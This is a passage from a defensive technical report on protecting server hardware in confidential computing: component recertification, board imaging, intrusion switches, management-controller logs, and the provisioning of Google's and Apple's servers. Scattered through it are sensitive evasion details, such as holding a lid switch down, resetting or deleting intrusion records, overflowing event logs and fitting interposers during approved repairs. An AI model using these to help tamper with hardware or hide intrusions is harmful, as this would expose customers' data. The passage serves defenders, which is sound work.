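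The NIST demonstration used several methods to update the records of a machine's components. With a delta certificate, the owner signs a statement of what changed and links it to the manufacturer's original certificate. Each later repair adds another link, and a verifier has to follow the whole chain to learn what the machine should now contain. With Intel's system, the owner uploads the new configuration and Intel issues new files. For Dell servers, the manufacturer's technicians create a new manifest with special tools, and the same Dell authority that signed the original signs the new one.

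According to a 2023 edition of Dell's guide, however, the verification product "does not include VAR or Part Replacement scenarios". A VAR is a reseller that modifies machines before selling them on. The re-signing that Diamond and colleagues describe may have been a separate service, or available only to some customers. The standard product may not recertify Dell servers that a provider repairs itself.

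It also matters who signs the update. A delta certificate helps an honest provider keep track of its own technicians. But a provider under inspection would be certifying its own changes, so an inspector would want the manufacturer's signature as well, or a chance to watch the repair.

Recertification can even hide tampering. The new list describes whatever is in the server at the time of the scan, so someone who installs a malicious part during an approved repair can get it approved too. The provider should therefore compare the server with its old list before the repair, to catch earlier changes, and again afterward, when the only differences should be those on the work order. The technician also has to account for the removed part, and the server should attest again before it receives customers' data. An interposer fitted during the same visit would still pass all of these checks, so someone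 should inspect the open board before closing the case.

Replacing a motherboard usually requires a new base certificate rather than a delta certificate. The TPM is normally attached to the motherboard, and the original certificate is tied to that TPM, so a new TPM gives the server a new identity.

Spare parts have their own custody history, which may include years on a shelf. Diamond and colleagues illustrate the danger with a fictional company that replaces its servers in a hurry, working nights and weekends with help from a reseller's technicians. The new machines contain counterfeit parts and malicious software, and the reseller later finds more counterfeits in its warehouse. A provider can reduce this risk by checking spares on arrival as carefully as complete servers and recording each part's identity before storing it.

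When a provider retires a server, it has to close the server's tracking record. Microsoft's key management system tracks devices through decommissioning and can revoke the identities it has issued, which should stop a discarded server from rejoining Azure. Revocation does not disable the processor's own attestation key, so the provider should also destroy the processor or ensure verifiers reject its chip ID.

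## Inspecting server boards with cameras and X-rays

A passive interposer has no serial number to report, so it doesn't appear in a component list, but it takes up space on the board. An inspector can look for it by comparing a picture of the board with a golden reference, which is a trusted image or record of a correctly built board.

Electronics factories already photograph boards to catch manufacturing faults. *BoardVision* (2025), for example, describes a system that checks motherboards for defects such as missing screws, loose wiring and scratches. Tampering is harder to find than a fault, because an attacker can choose parts that look as if they belong.

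### How the comparison works

Suppose a server board with about 1,000 parts arrives at a data center. A technician puts it under a camera with fixed lighting and takes overlapping close-up photographs, which software joins into one image.

The software then aligns this image with the reference, using landmarks such as screw holes. A small error at this stage spoils every later comparison. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, had this problem when comparing microscope images of chips with the chips' design files. Their joined images were slightly trapezoidal, so the team had to correct the perspective as well as shift, resize and rotate the images.

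Next, the software crops the image around each part's expected location and compares the part's shape, color, markings and position with the reference. It also checks areas that should be empty, since someone who adds a part may leave all the expected ones in place. It scores each comparison and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a set threshold.

Two genuine capacitors from the same batch never look exactly alike, because the solder and printing vary slightly. A strict threshold for visual differences therefore flags many genuine parts, while a loose one misses some altered parts. According to *BoardVision*, a single detection program can usually keep either false alarms or misses low, but rarely both.

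A person then reviews each alarm. Most will be caused by dust, a shadow or an approved substitute part. If the reviewer can't explain a difference, the board goes into quarantine, like a server that fails its component check.

### A reference for the design and a record of one board

Inspectors need a trusted baseline to compare the board with because the published specifications of its parts are too vague. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards and defenses against them, explains that datasheets rarely describe a part's appearance in enough detail and that the permitted dimensions vary considerably. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) states that interpreting the images becomes subjective and error-prone without a trusted baseline.

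One option is a reference for the board's design, made from the design files or from a sample board that the owner trusts. It works for every board of that model and can expose a part that the factory added. But it has to allow for every legitimate difference between boards, such as a second supplier's capacitors or a new style of label.

The other option is to compare each board with an earlier record of itself. The factory photographs the board before shipping it, much as Apple says it does for its Private Cloud Compute servers, and the recipient photographs it again on arrival. The software can then use a stricter threshold, because the shape of each solder joint and the position of each scratch should also match. This comparison can also reveal that someone has swapped the board for another of the same model.

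An individual record cannot reveal tampering that happened before the first photograph. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend a golden reference, or cryptographic checks between the chips, whenever the factory or a component supplier might have tampered with the board. A provider worried about tampering both at the factory and in transit would need to compare each board first with its design and later with an earlier photograph of the same board. The provider would also need to renew the individual record at every repair, as with the component list.

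### What each kind of image shows

An ordinary camera is quick and cheap, but it captures only surfaces. X-rays pass through the board and the plastic packages of its chips, and denser materials such as copper and solder absorb more of them. A flat X-ray therefore shows wiring and solder joints hidden from a camera, but features at different depths overlap in the image, including parts on opposite sides of the board.

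Computed tomography (CT) separates these layers. The scanner takes X-ray images from many angles, and software reconstructs the board's three-dimensional structure from them. Harrison and colleagues mention CT as a way to find components hidden between a board's layers.

| Method | What it shows | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shape, color, markings and position of parts on the surface | Anything underneath a part or inside the board |
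| Flat X-ray | Wiring, solder joints and some structure inside packages | Features that overlap, and a chip's circuits |
| Computed tomography | The same features with depth, including parts buried in the board | A chip's circuits, when the scan covers a whole board |
| Electron microscope | Individual logic cells in a chip that someone has cut open | Changes that leave the visible layout the same |

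A CT scan can be very detailed or cover a large object, but not both in a reasonable time. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) report in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* that commercial scanners for small samples have a resolution of 300 nanometers to 1 micrometer. Their laboratory scanner at NIST reached 75 to 80 nanometers on a chip, and scans using X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, have reached 4 nanometers.

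The NIST scan took just over 10 hours and covered about 1,200 cubic micrometers, roughly a cube with sides a tenth the width of a human hair. The team estimates that a scan of under two hours would have given a comparable image. Even at that speed, one machine would take more than 60 years to scan the circuit layers of a chip one centimeter square, if those layers were as thin as the sample's. The researchers also had to grind their chip down to a sliver before scanning it.

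A whole board gets a much coarser picture because it has to sit farther from the X-ray source. In this type of scanner, the magnification equals the source-to-detector distance divided by the source-to-object distance. The NIST sample sat about 10 micrometers from the source and the detector 256 millimeters away, which gives a magnification of about 25,000. For a server board 40 centimeters wide to rotate in front of the source, its center would have to be at least 20 centimeters away. At that distance, with the same detector one meter from the source, the magnification would be 5. The detector would capture an area only about 3 centimeters wide at a time, and each pixel would cover 15 micrometers of the board. That is fine enough to show copper traces and solder joints, but not transistors, which are hundreds of times smaller.

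None of these images shows what a memory chip has stored, so a board looks the same after someone reprograms the flash chip that holds its management controller's firmware. Inspecting the board therefore complements measuring its firmware but cannot replace it.

### How reliably inspection finds changes

There is little evidence on how well inspection detects tampering with boards. Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measured how much a realistic attack disturbs a board or how small a disturbance an inspection method can detect. Researchers usually report which of their own test cases a method caught, and because each team picks different cases, nobody can compare the results or predict performance against a real attacker. *BoardVision* compares two detection programs on the same set of motherboard images, but those images show assembly defects rather than tampering. This evidence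 does not support a general detection rate for tampered server boards.

Researchers have tested chip inspection more rigorously. Puschner and colleagues split into a red team, which made changes, and a blue team, which had to find them without knowing where they were. They used four chips, with smallest features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. The red team could not alter finished chips, so it made ten changes to each chip's design file instead. In four places the altered file showed only filler where the chip had a logic cell (a small standard circuit), and in the other six it showed a different logic cell from the one on the chip.

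The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Its software checked about 3.4 million cells against the design files and found all 30 changes on the three older chips and seven of the ten on the 28-nanometer chip. It also flagged 517 unchanged cells, 161 of them because of dust or debris. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, one speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on the smallest chip.

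The team suggested that sharper images might have caught the three misses. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on the same images. The researchers combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell to cancel out noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. Their method caught all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier software had missed. On the 28-nanometer chip, it also cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. But on the 65-nanometer chip, false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias.

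They also found that some cells with opposite logical functions have the same pattern of vias, so sharper images of this kind would not tell them apart. The 28-nanometer chip's cell library contained five such pairs, while each of the other libraries had one or none. In a simulated processor design, swapping two or three closely matching cells disabled the checks that keep ordinary programs out of protected memory. The red team in the 2023 study chose its changes at random, so the study probably overstates how well the method would detect changes made by an attacker who knows the library.

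Chip designers can avoid this weakness more easily than inspectors can detect it. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in those five pairs from their 28-nanometer design, the chip grew by only 0.013%. They expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, so inspection may work less well on the processors and GPUs in current servers, whose features are much smaller than 28 nanometers.

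This process destroys the chip, so a data center could not use it to examine working chips. It is also slow. Imaging just under one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip took about 36 hours, so one microscope would need about five months to image a square centimeter.

Boards are easier to inspect than chips, but also easier to attack. Harrison and colleagues note that the features an attacker has to change on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than on a chip. They reviewed more than fifty board attacks and concluded that proper use of cryptography could have prevented most of them. If two chips encrypt and authenticate all the data they exchange, even a tiny, well-hidden implant on the wire can't read the data or change it unnoticed.

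They advise relying on cryptography first and inspecting whatever it leaves exposed. In confidential computing, that includes the memory slots, because memory encryption did not stop DDRop.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose a provider inspects 10,000 boards with 1,000 parts each, and the software wrongly flags one genuine part in 100,000. The software makes 10 million comparisons and raises about 100 false alarms. If one board has been altered and the software catches it, about 1 alarm in 101 is real.

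At 15 minutes each, one reviewer could check a hundred alarms in 25 hours, which is manageable. The greater danger is that the reviewer gets used to finding nothing. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time but would miss the one board that had been tampered with. The provider could test its reviewers by slipping in a few boards that it has altered itself.

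The workload depends heavily on the error rate. Puschner and colleagues' software wrongly flagged about 1.5 cells in every 10,000. Recognizing board parts is a different task from recognizing chip cells, but at that rate the same 10,000 boards would produce about 1,500 false alarms, which would take 375 hours to review.

Errors also tend to occur together. If the factory switches to another supplier's capacitor, the software may flag that capacitor on every new board, giving the provider thousands of alarms with one cause. The sensible response is to confirm the change with the board's designer and examine a few of the new capacitors before adding the part to the reference.

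The provider could reduce the work by photographing all 10,000 boards and X-raying only the hundred or so that raise alarms, few enough for a slow scan to be practical. The X-rays would rule out false alarms but wouldn't find anything the camera missed. A provider worried about parts buried inside the board would also have to X-ray some boards that look normal.

### What inspection could have settled about Supermicro

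Many papers on board inspection begin with an unconfirmed story from October 2018. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on motherboards sold by Supermicro, a Californian server maker, while factories in China were building them. According to Meyer's (2018) summary, *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*, the chips imitated an ordinary component and gave spies remote access to the servers. Security testers allegedly found them on servers from Elemental, a video company that Amazon was about to buy, and Apple allegedly found others in 2015. Bloomberg said it had interviewed 17 people, including six current and former senior national security officials.

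The companies denied it in unusually direct terms. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips or "hardware manipulations" in any server. Its best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with an infected driver on one Supermicro server in an Apple laboratory, an infection Apple had judged accidental. Amazon Web Services (AWS) said in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article* that it had commissioned only one outside security assessment of Elemental, which found no modified chips or hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, according to Fortune (2018).

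In December, Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had examined a "representative sample" of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board shown in the article, boards bought by companies named in it, and newer boards. Menn (2018) reported in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* that a source told Reuters the firm was Nardello & Co and had also checked software and design files.

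Investigators could have proved Bloomberg's central claim quite easily with one altered board, a record of who had held it, and a trusted reference to compare it with. They could have shown that a part did not belong on the board, X-rayed it, cut it open and demonstrated what it did. Nobody has publicly produced such a board. Schneier argued in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) that if spies had put chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared.

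Disproving the claim by inspection is harder. Nardello's result makes widespread tampering with the tested models unlikely, but a clean sample cannot rule out a few altered boards sent to chosen customers. Supermicro did not tell customers how many boards Nardello had examined or whether Nardello had X-rayed them. Supermicro also commissioned the review and probably supplied the design files.

An implant might not have stood out in a photograph, either. The hardware expert Andrew Huang doubted Bloomberg's account partly because its implants were recognizable as implants, according to Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation of how hardware implants and supply chain hacks work* (2019). Huang showed that implants need not look different from normal components. This counts against Bloomberg's account, but it also means a visual check that found nothing would be weak evidence that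 a board was clean.

Only documents and witnesses, not inspections, could settle whether Apple and Amazon had found chips in 2015 and kept quiet. Bloomberg returned to the subject in 2021 with some named sources. One of them, the investor Mike Janke, said the FBI had briefed two security companies about malicious chips added to Supermicro boards. Pixel Envy (2021), a commentary site, pointed out that there were still no photographs of the chips or demonstrations of the attack. Supermicro (2021) replied that it had never found malicious chips and quoted the National Security Agency, which said it could not confirm that the incident had occurred. The evidence is strongly against implants on the scale Bloomberg described. A small operation against a few customers remains possible, though nobody has shown that one took place.

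Harrison and colleagues found Bloomberg's technical details too thin to analyze, so they examined plausible versions of the attack that other researchers had built. (The conference version of their paper lists the lead author's employer as Bloomberg L.P., which owns the news organization.) In one, security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that an implant on the wire between the management controller and its flash chip could alter firmware as it loaded. A controller that checked the firmware's signature would have rejected the altered code, even if no one had noticed the implant.

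### Who makes and keeps the reference

A reference made from an altered board will match every other board with the same alteration. If the factory is a suspect, the provider should not let it choose the reference board. The provider can instead build the reference from design files obtained from the company that designed the board. Puschner and colleagues compared chips with their design files in this way, assuming that the design could be trusted but the factory might not be. A dishonest designer would defeat this check, because the malicious part would already be in the files.

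A provider that uses a sample board can examine it much more thoroughly than the rest, because the sample doesn't need to run afterward. Specialists can X-ray it for days, take it apart layer by layer and open some of its chips. This gives the provider good reason to trust the sample as a reference, but the provider learns nothing from it about the chips on the other boards.

The stored reference also needs protection, because someone who can replace it, loosen the threshold or delete an alarm can get an altered board approved without touching the camera. The provider can sign each image and put its hash in a ledger like the one that protects Microsoft's device identities. Different people should maintain the references and review the alarms. The provider also has to tie each image to the right machine, for example by photographing the board's serial number and recording the identity of its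 root of trust at the same time.

These precautions work only if the provider is honest. A dishonest provider could keep pictures of clean boards and install different boards. An outside verifier would have to take its own pictures of the installed boards and compare them with a reference that the provider could not alter.

Getting that reference may be difficult. Supermicro says that, to guard against tampering, no single employee, team or contractor has unrestricted access to its complete board design. A manufacturer with such a rule is unlikely to give the full files to a foreign inspector. Instead, the inspector could photograph each board at the start of an agreement and look for changes on later visits, but this would not reveal an unauthorized part that was already there.

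## Chassis switches, management controllers and alarm logs

Photographs show a board's condition only at the moment they are taken, so a provider also needs to know when someone could have reached the board between inspections. Dell, HPE, Cisco and Lenovo sell servers with a switch under the lid for this purpose. The switch usually reports to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC).

### From an open lid to an alarm

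Suppose someone lifts the lid of a running server. This releases a small switch under the lid, which changes the signal on a wire. The BMC detects the change, records it in its event log and sends an alert over the management network. A central system checks for a work order covering the server and finds none, so it moves the customers' workloads to other machines, cuts the server off from the network and calls a guard to the rack. The guard may find an intruder, but a loose switch cable can trigger the same alert.

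The log entry often follows IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), a long-established standard that Intel publishes. IPMI has separate codes for a general chassis intrusion and for intrusions into the drive bay, processor area, expansion-card area and fan area. The entry also shows whether the condition has started or ended, so opening and closing a lid can produce two entries. Server makers decide which intrusion sensors to fit. A BMC can also respond to certain events itself by sending an alert, restarting the server or switching it off.

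Redfish, a newer standard from the industry group DMTF, defines an intrusion status that other software can read over the network. The status is "Normal", "HardwareIntrusion" if a door, lock or similar barrier is insecure, or "TamperingDetected". Redfish can also report whether a rack's front and rear doors are open or locked.

The owner chooses how the status returns to normal. With automatic re-arming, it resets as soon as the lid closes, so a program that checks the status every ten minutes could miss a five-minute opening unless it also reads the log. With manual re-arming, the warning stays until someone resets it. OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC system, re-arms automatically by default, according to Ly's *intrusionsensor*, the code change that added the manual option.

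In manual mode, a second opening before the reset looks the same as the first. Ly's tests also show that someone can reset the sensor while the cover is still off. The status then changes to "Normal" and stays that way when the cover goes back on.

### Openings while the power is off

A switch that works only while the server has power would miss any tampering in a warehouse or truck. Cisco (2024) avoids this by powering the switch from the motherboard battery, so detection continues while the server is unplugged. Dell says its sensors also work without mains power, and that a server opened in transit will log the event once it has power again. In *Do you want to defend applications and data*, HPE promises a log entry "even if the server is powered off". That may not cover an unplugged server, because a BMC normally runs on standby power while the server is off but plugged in.

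A log entry written after power returns may not show when the lid opened, or how many times. If the server has just arrived, staff would have to use the carrier's handover records to narrow down the time.

Openings with the power off deserve more suspicion, because an attacker would usually switch the server off before fitting an interposer. Dell's troubleshooting article *PowerEdge* lists separate messages for a chassis opened with the power on and one opened with the power off. For the power-off message, an older Dell manual tells the owner to close the chassis and verify the hardware inventory, but that check would not reveal a passive interposer.

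Vendors differ most in what happens after detection. On an ordinary rack server, the switch creates an entry in the event log, according to Lenovo's *Intrusion switch replacement*. Lenovo's ThinkEdge servers can go into a lockdown, described in *System Lockdown Mode*, in which the server cannot start and nobody can use the key that unlocks its encrypted drives. The owner can set the server to lock down if someone moves it, and with motion detection on, it also locks down if its security battery runs out. Lenovo Press explains that these servers are meant to operate outside traditional data centers, where a thief might carry one away. In a guarded hall full of customers' workloads, a provider has more reason to worry that a faulty switch will shut down a healthy machine.

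Faulty switches cause false alarms. The Dell article warns that an intrusion message can be false and suggests reseating the lid and the switch's cable. NetApp's *iDRAC reports alert "The chassis is open while the power is off"* describes the alert appearing every 14 days on a storage server that is running normally.

Dell tells technicians to test a suspect switch by pressing it by hand and confirming that the error clears. An attacker who found a way to hold the switch down while lifting the lid could therefore avoid triggering it. The switch also won't detect someone who reaches the board through another opening, because it only senses pressure on its button.

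### Who can clear the record

Closing the lid does not normally erase the log entry. On some HPE storage servers, for example, an amber warning light goes out when the cover closes, but the log keeps the event. HPE recommends clearing the event afterwards. This makes sense for maintenance, because old warnings could hide new ones, but the provider should save a copy elsewhere first.

Under IPMI, a person with ordinary user access can read the log. Someone with operator access, the next level up, can also clear it, delete a single entry, add a false one, change the log's clock or stop a particular sensor from creating events. IPMI has special events for a cleared log and for disabled logging, which may draw attention to those actions, but deleting a single entry would probably be harder to notice.

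IPMI allows the BMC to accept any command without authentication over its internal connection to the main processor, so software running on the server itself may not need a login. A command that can switch event logging off works only through this connection. An administrator can configure a BMC to refuse particular commands, but the provider has to do so on every server.

This is awkward for confidential computing, which assumes that the host's software may be hostile. An attacker who controls the server's operating system, as the TEE.fail attack required, might also be able to delete the record that the case was opened.

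Redfish has a similar weakness, because a user with permission to change the setting can return a manually re-armed sensor to "Normal" or switch it to automatic re-arming. Some products record such changes. For example, a Lenovo event list on ManualsLib includes a message that shows which user changed intrusion detection and from what network address. That message deters a technician with an individual account but does little if several people share a password.

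Event logs can also fill up. According to a Dell manual, the server then stops recording new events or may overwrite old ones. An attacker who can trigger many harmless events might overwrite the record of tampering.

The practical remedy is to copy each event immediately to a separate system that server administrators cannot edit. Deleting the local entry then creates a mismatch between the two logs. An attacker can still disconnect the management network before opening the lid, so the separate system should treat an unexpected loss of contact as a possible opening and compare the logs again after the server reconnects.

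### When the BMC itself is compromised

A central copy of the alarm log preserves only what the BMC sends. An attacker who controls the BMC can make it report a closed lid while the server is open, or omit the event.

BMCs are attractive targets because they let administrators restart a server, change its settings and update its firmware remotely. Researchers have documented flaws that allowed attackers to bypass a BMC's login, run their own code on it or install altered firmware. Some of that firmware could survive reinstalling the server's main operating system. Trammell Hudson's implant showed that physical attacks are also possible.

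Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* (2024) describes a partial defense. On machines with a hardware root of trust, the BMC's firmware can attest that it started safely. According to the paper, this gives more assurance that the events Google's detection systems receive are valid.

If an intruder replaces the BMC's firmware with a version that ignores the lid switch, the root of trust measures the new firmware as it loads, and the central system detects that the measurement is not on its approved list. The system can then treat the BMC's reports as unreliable and take the server out of service. The same check would detect an older firmware version with known flaws, if the provider has removed that version from the list.

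The measurement covers the firmware as it was at startup, which may have been months ago. An attacker who takes over the BMC through a flaw after startup can leave the stored firmware unchanged, so the next measurement will still look correct. Attesting the firmware also does not show that the switch is working. If someone holds the switch down, genuine firmware will accurately report that it is pressed.

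Newer BMCs also isolate their most sensitive functions. Dell's iDRAC 10 has a separate security processor for credentials and critical processes, and HPE's iLO 7 has a tamper-resistant security enclave. Such a processor could make the intrusion record more trustworthy if it read the switch directly and signed each event. If ordinary BMC firmware reads the switch and passes the result to the security processor, the signature shows only that the message has not changed since the firmware sent it.

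### Google's controls around the rack

Google Cloud's paper is mainly about insiders who are already allowed onto the data center floor. It defines the "physical-to-logical space" as the area from arm's length of a machine in a rack to the software running on it. Google compares this to a locked mobile phone, which its owner still wouldn't hand to a stranger.

Google first limits an insider's physical access to the hardware. It removes or disables exposed ports and locks the remaining ones in firmware. It encrypts stored data, monitors drives and other storage for tampering, and uses device attestation to keep unauthorized devices out, where the hardware supports this. "In certain scenarios", it also encloses the rack behind locked doors that can set off alarms. The paper does not give the share of racks with these enclosures, so a customer cannot assume that a particular server has one.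 Google Cloud also keeps some servers in other companies' data centers.

*Building core strength* (Farag and Plybon, 2023), an earlier summary of the paper, lists another control, which allowed only staff with a valid, time-limited reason into a secure enclosure. The version of the paper last updated in May 2024 omits this control. Google may have dropped the practice or only stopped describing it.

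Each machine reports events such as login attempts, newly inserted devices and alarms from an enclosure's tamper sensor. The BMC or a program in the operating system can send these reports. Google combines signals from different sources to find the few events that need immediate action. Its example is a rack door alarm together with a signal that a server's chassis has opened. Either signal alone might have an innocent cause, but a lid switch is unlikely to fail just as somebody forces the rack door. Requiring both signals would reduce false alarms, at the risk of missing an intruder who disables one sensor.

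Google describes three automatic responses to a high-risk event. Programs on the affected machines can shut down sensitive services and wipe their data. The network can isolate the whole rack, and Google can restart the workloads on other machines or in another data center. Isolating a rack interrupts every server in it, including those nobody touched, which is another reason to combine signals before acting.

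### Whether an intruder could still extract data

The paper concludes that an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data" and can't move from it to other systems. This is plausible for someone who forces open a protected rack and triggers both alarms, because they may have only seconds before the response begins, and stealing a key with TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. If they steal the drives, encryption protects the data. But the paper gives no response times or test results, and the controls it describes can't guarantee everything it claims.

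An interposer attack can succeed even if the wiping program finishes first. Switching the server off to fit the device already stops the workloads, so the danger comes when the server goes back into use with the interposer still inside. Google's paper describes how workloads leave a suspicious machine, but not what inspection the machine must pass before it receives new ones. If a provider returned the machine to service after checking only its software and parts list, DDRop could expose the next customer's data.

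Wiping the workload also leaves the processor's attestation key in place. An attacker who had stolen the key could still use it to trick customers into sending data to another machine after Google wiped the original server. If a server was opened without explanation for long enough to steal the key, the provider should therefore stop accepting that processor's chip ID.

A rogue technician may not trigger the high-risk combination, because the rack door opens with permission and a chassis signal from the server under repair is expected. The technician could fit an interposer during the repair, or open a neighboring server and hope staff treat the alarm as a mistake. Google's controls would also miss an interposer that was inside the server when it arrived.

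The controls protect against an outsider or a disloyal employee only if Google acts on the signals. A provider that wanted to read a workload could turn off the automatic response or arrange an authorized visit. Google's claim is best read as covering intruders it is trying to stop, on racks with working sensors.

### Separating repairs from intrusions

A large provider opens servers every day for legitimate reasons. If it runs 100,000 servers and opens 5% of them for service each year, that is 5,000 openings a year, or about 14 a day.

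With work orders, guards don't have to investigate most of these alarms. Before a repair, the provider records the server's identity, the technician, the expected start and finish, and the parts to replace. The central system compares each alarm with the work order and the badge records for the room or rack. If the provider uses time-limited access to racks, as Farag and Plybon described, the door should open only for the technician named in the order.

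Faulty switches add to the total. If one server in a thousand raised a false alarm every 14 days, as in NetApp's case, the fleet would produce about 7 false alarms a day. These would have no matching work orders, and they would far outnumber real intrusions. The provider can reduce them quickly by repairing the hundred faulty switches instead of investigating each alarm separately. But it should inspect each server before blaming the switch, since an attacker could create a pattern of false alarms to make a later, real one look routine.

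Paperwork errors would leave a smaller problem. If one repair in fifty had the wrong server or time on its work order, there would be 100 mismatches a year, or about two a week. That is few enough for the provider to review camera footage and question the technician each time. The table gives examples of how a provider might treat different records.

| Record | Possible explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
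| The right server opens during the approved time | Normal repair, or tampering under cover of one | Inspect the board and compare its parts with the work order |
| The server next to the one on the order opens | Mistake, or misuse of a genuine order | Isolate both servers and review the footage |
| The right server stays open long after the expected finish | Difficult repair, or extra work inside the case | Question the technician and inspect the board |
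| A server reports an opening when power first returns | Opening in storage or transit, or a faulty switch | Keep the server in quarantine and examine it |
| A running server reports an opening with no order or door alarm | Faulty switch, or someone already inside the rack | Move the workloads and send someone to look |
| A server stops reporting without explanation | Network fault, or a disabled BMC | Treat it as a possible opening |

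The first row is the hardest case to detect, because a rogue technician with a genuine memory repair order can install an interposer without creating a mismatch. The log can only show which server to inspect.

With 14 repairs a day, the provider can check every board before the technician closes the lid. Taking photographs might add five minutes to each repair, or 70 minutes a day across the fleet. A second person, or software the technician does not control, should compare the photographs with the reference.

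### What customers see in an attestation report

Customers do not normally learn any of this from remote attestation. Opening the lid changes nothing in the AMD report from the WhatsApp exchange, because the report is generated inside the processor and the lid switch is connected to a separate controller on the board.

Attestation of the wider server also usually omits whether the lid has been opened. Dell describes checks that measure the hardware, BIOS (the main startup firmware), operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) when the server starts. Cisco gives the example of a report that the host started with secure boot enabled and with signed code. Opening the lid after startup would not change measurements already taken.

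HPE's Server Configuration Lock comes closer, because it records a fingerprint of the server's firmware and hardware and displays an alert at startup if either has changed. But the alert goes to whoever runs the server, so a cloud customer would see it only if the provider passed it on. The lock, too, would miss a passive interposer.

A provider could connect the lid switch to attestation indirectly, by withdrawing a server's certificate after an unexplained opening or removing the server's chip ID from the list that customers' devices accept. Customers could then check the provider's certificate along with the processor's report, without interpreting the switch data. Apple fits a tamper switch to its Private Cloud Compute servers and also certifies each machine individually.

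The certificate would be useful to a customer who trusted the provider to investigate openings honestly. It would not be enough for someone checking the provider itself, because the provider runs the BMC, writes the work orders and decides whether to withdraw the certificate. An outside verifier could install its own sensor with its own signing key, but would have to protect that sensor from a provider with unlimited time alone with it.

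## How Apple provisions its Private Cloud Compute servers

In Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), users' devices send data to a server only if that server has its own certificate. Apple inspects every server, which it calls a PCC node, before issuing the certificate. During provisioning, Apple carries out the physical and software checks and certifies a key that only that node holds.

Apple plans for the possibility that these checks will fail. Its 2024 announcement describes an attacker with physical access and enough skill to defeat some of a node's hardware protections, who might read data during processing. Apple intends its supply-chain checks to make such attacks expensive to repeat on many nodes and likely to be discovered. If an attacker compromises only a few nodes, Apple relies on a routing method it calls target diffusion, which should stop the attacker from choosing whose data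 those nodes receive.

Apple designed both defenses when PCC ran only on Apple chips. The nodes with those chips remain in service alongside the Google servers Apple added in 2026.

### From the factory to the data center

Apple began shipping servers from a new factory in Houston in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Before a server leaves the factory, Apple inventories its components and takes high-resolution images of them. Workers then seal the server and activate its tamper switch.

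The images show the inside of the server just before it is closed for shipping. Someone who opens it in a warehouse has to defeat the switch or hide its alarm. Any part they add will be missing from the factory images, even a passive device that an electronic inventory would not detect.

When the node reaches the data center, Apple performs what it calls "extensive revalidation". Several Apple teams cross-check data from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors them. Apple does not identify the sources. If they included the factory's inventory and a separate shipping record, an employee who edited the inventory to match a swapped part would also have to change a record that another team controlled.

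The announcement does not specify whether the images come from a camera or an X-ray machine, or whether Apple takes new ones when the servers arrive. If Apple doesn't, the factory images are useful mainly for investigating a node that already looks suspicious. If it does, comparing the two sets would let Apple find a change that no other check had detected.

The announcement gives even less detail about the switch. Apple does not say whether a battery keeps it working during shipment, as Cisco's does, or whether opening the case erases the node's keys, stops the node from starting, or only creates a log entry.

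Repairs could also make tampering harder to detect. In August 2026 a leaker posted unverified photographs of what may be a PCC server. According to iClarified's *Leaked Images Show Alleged Apple M5 Server for Private Cloud Compute* (2026), the chassis holds up to 32 removable boards, and Notebookcheck thinks the design is meant for replacing boards on site. If the photographs are genuine and each board is a separate node, a technician who replaces one board would open a case containing up to 31 others. A single lid switch could not show which boards the technician touched, so Apple would have to inspect all of them before trusting them again.

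A common physical attack, which defeated Intel and AMD servers by placing an interposer in a memory slot, would be harder on Apple's nodes. PCC uses the same class of chip as Apple's consumer devices, and Apple's Mac chips have their memory inside the processor's package. A node with such a chip has no memory slot, so an attacker would have to open the package or tamper with other connections on the board, such as those to storage or the network.

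### The certificate ceremony

A node that passes revalidation still can't receive users' data, because it has no certificate. Each of Apple's chips contains an isolated security processor, the Secure Enclave, which has a unique secret fused into the silicon at the factory. The node derives its keys from that secret, and Apple certifies them. Apple says nobody can copy or extract the keys that decrypt requests.

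Apple issues the certificates in a ceremony, a scripted procedure for using an especially important signing key. The fullest public account comes from the accounting firm EY, which audits the provisioning process for Apple. Its report of June 2026 includes Apple's own description of the ceremony, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Members of three separate Apple teams take part. Without this quorum, nobody can issue a certificate.
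2. The participants confirm that they are using an approved version of the toolkit, the software that automates most of the work.
3. The toolkit runs five validation checks on each node. A node that fails any of them gets no certificate.
4. For each node that passes, the process generates a request for a signature.
5. Apple's certificate authority signs the requests with offline hardware security modules, devices that use a signing key without releasing it.

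The checks should confirm that the node arrived exactly as it left the factory. During the ceremony, the toolkit collects measurements of each node's running software and compares them with the approved values in Apple's public transparency log. Apple also requires the whole process to maintain a chain of custody for the hardware throughout its life, establish that the chip is authentic and has not been tampered with, and confirm that the node's configuration meets Apple's published policies. These requirements are not a list of the five checks.

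A single ceremony may cover thousands of nodes. Five checks on each of 4,000 nodes would produce 20,000 results. At one minute per result, a person would need about 333 hours to review them and would probably make mistakes. The toolkit does the same thing every time, but a fault in it could approve thousands of bad nodes at once.

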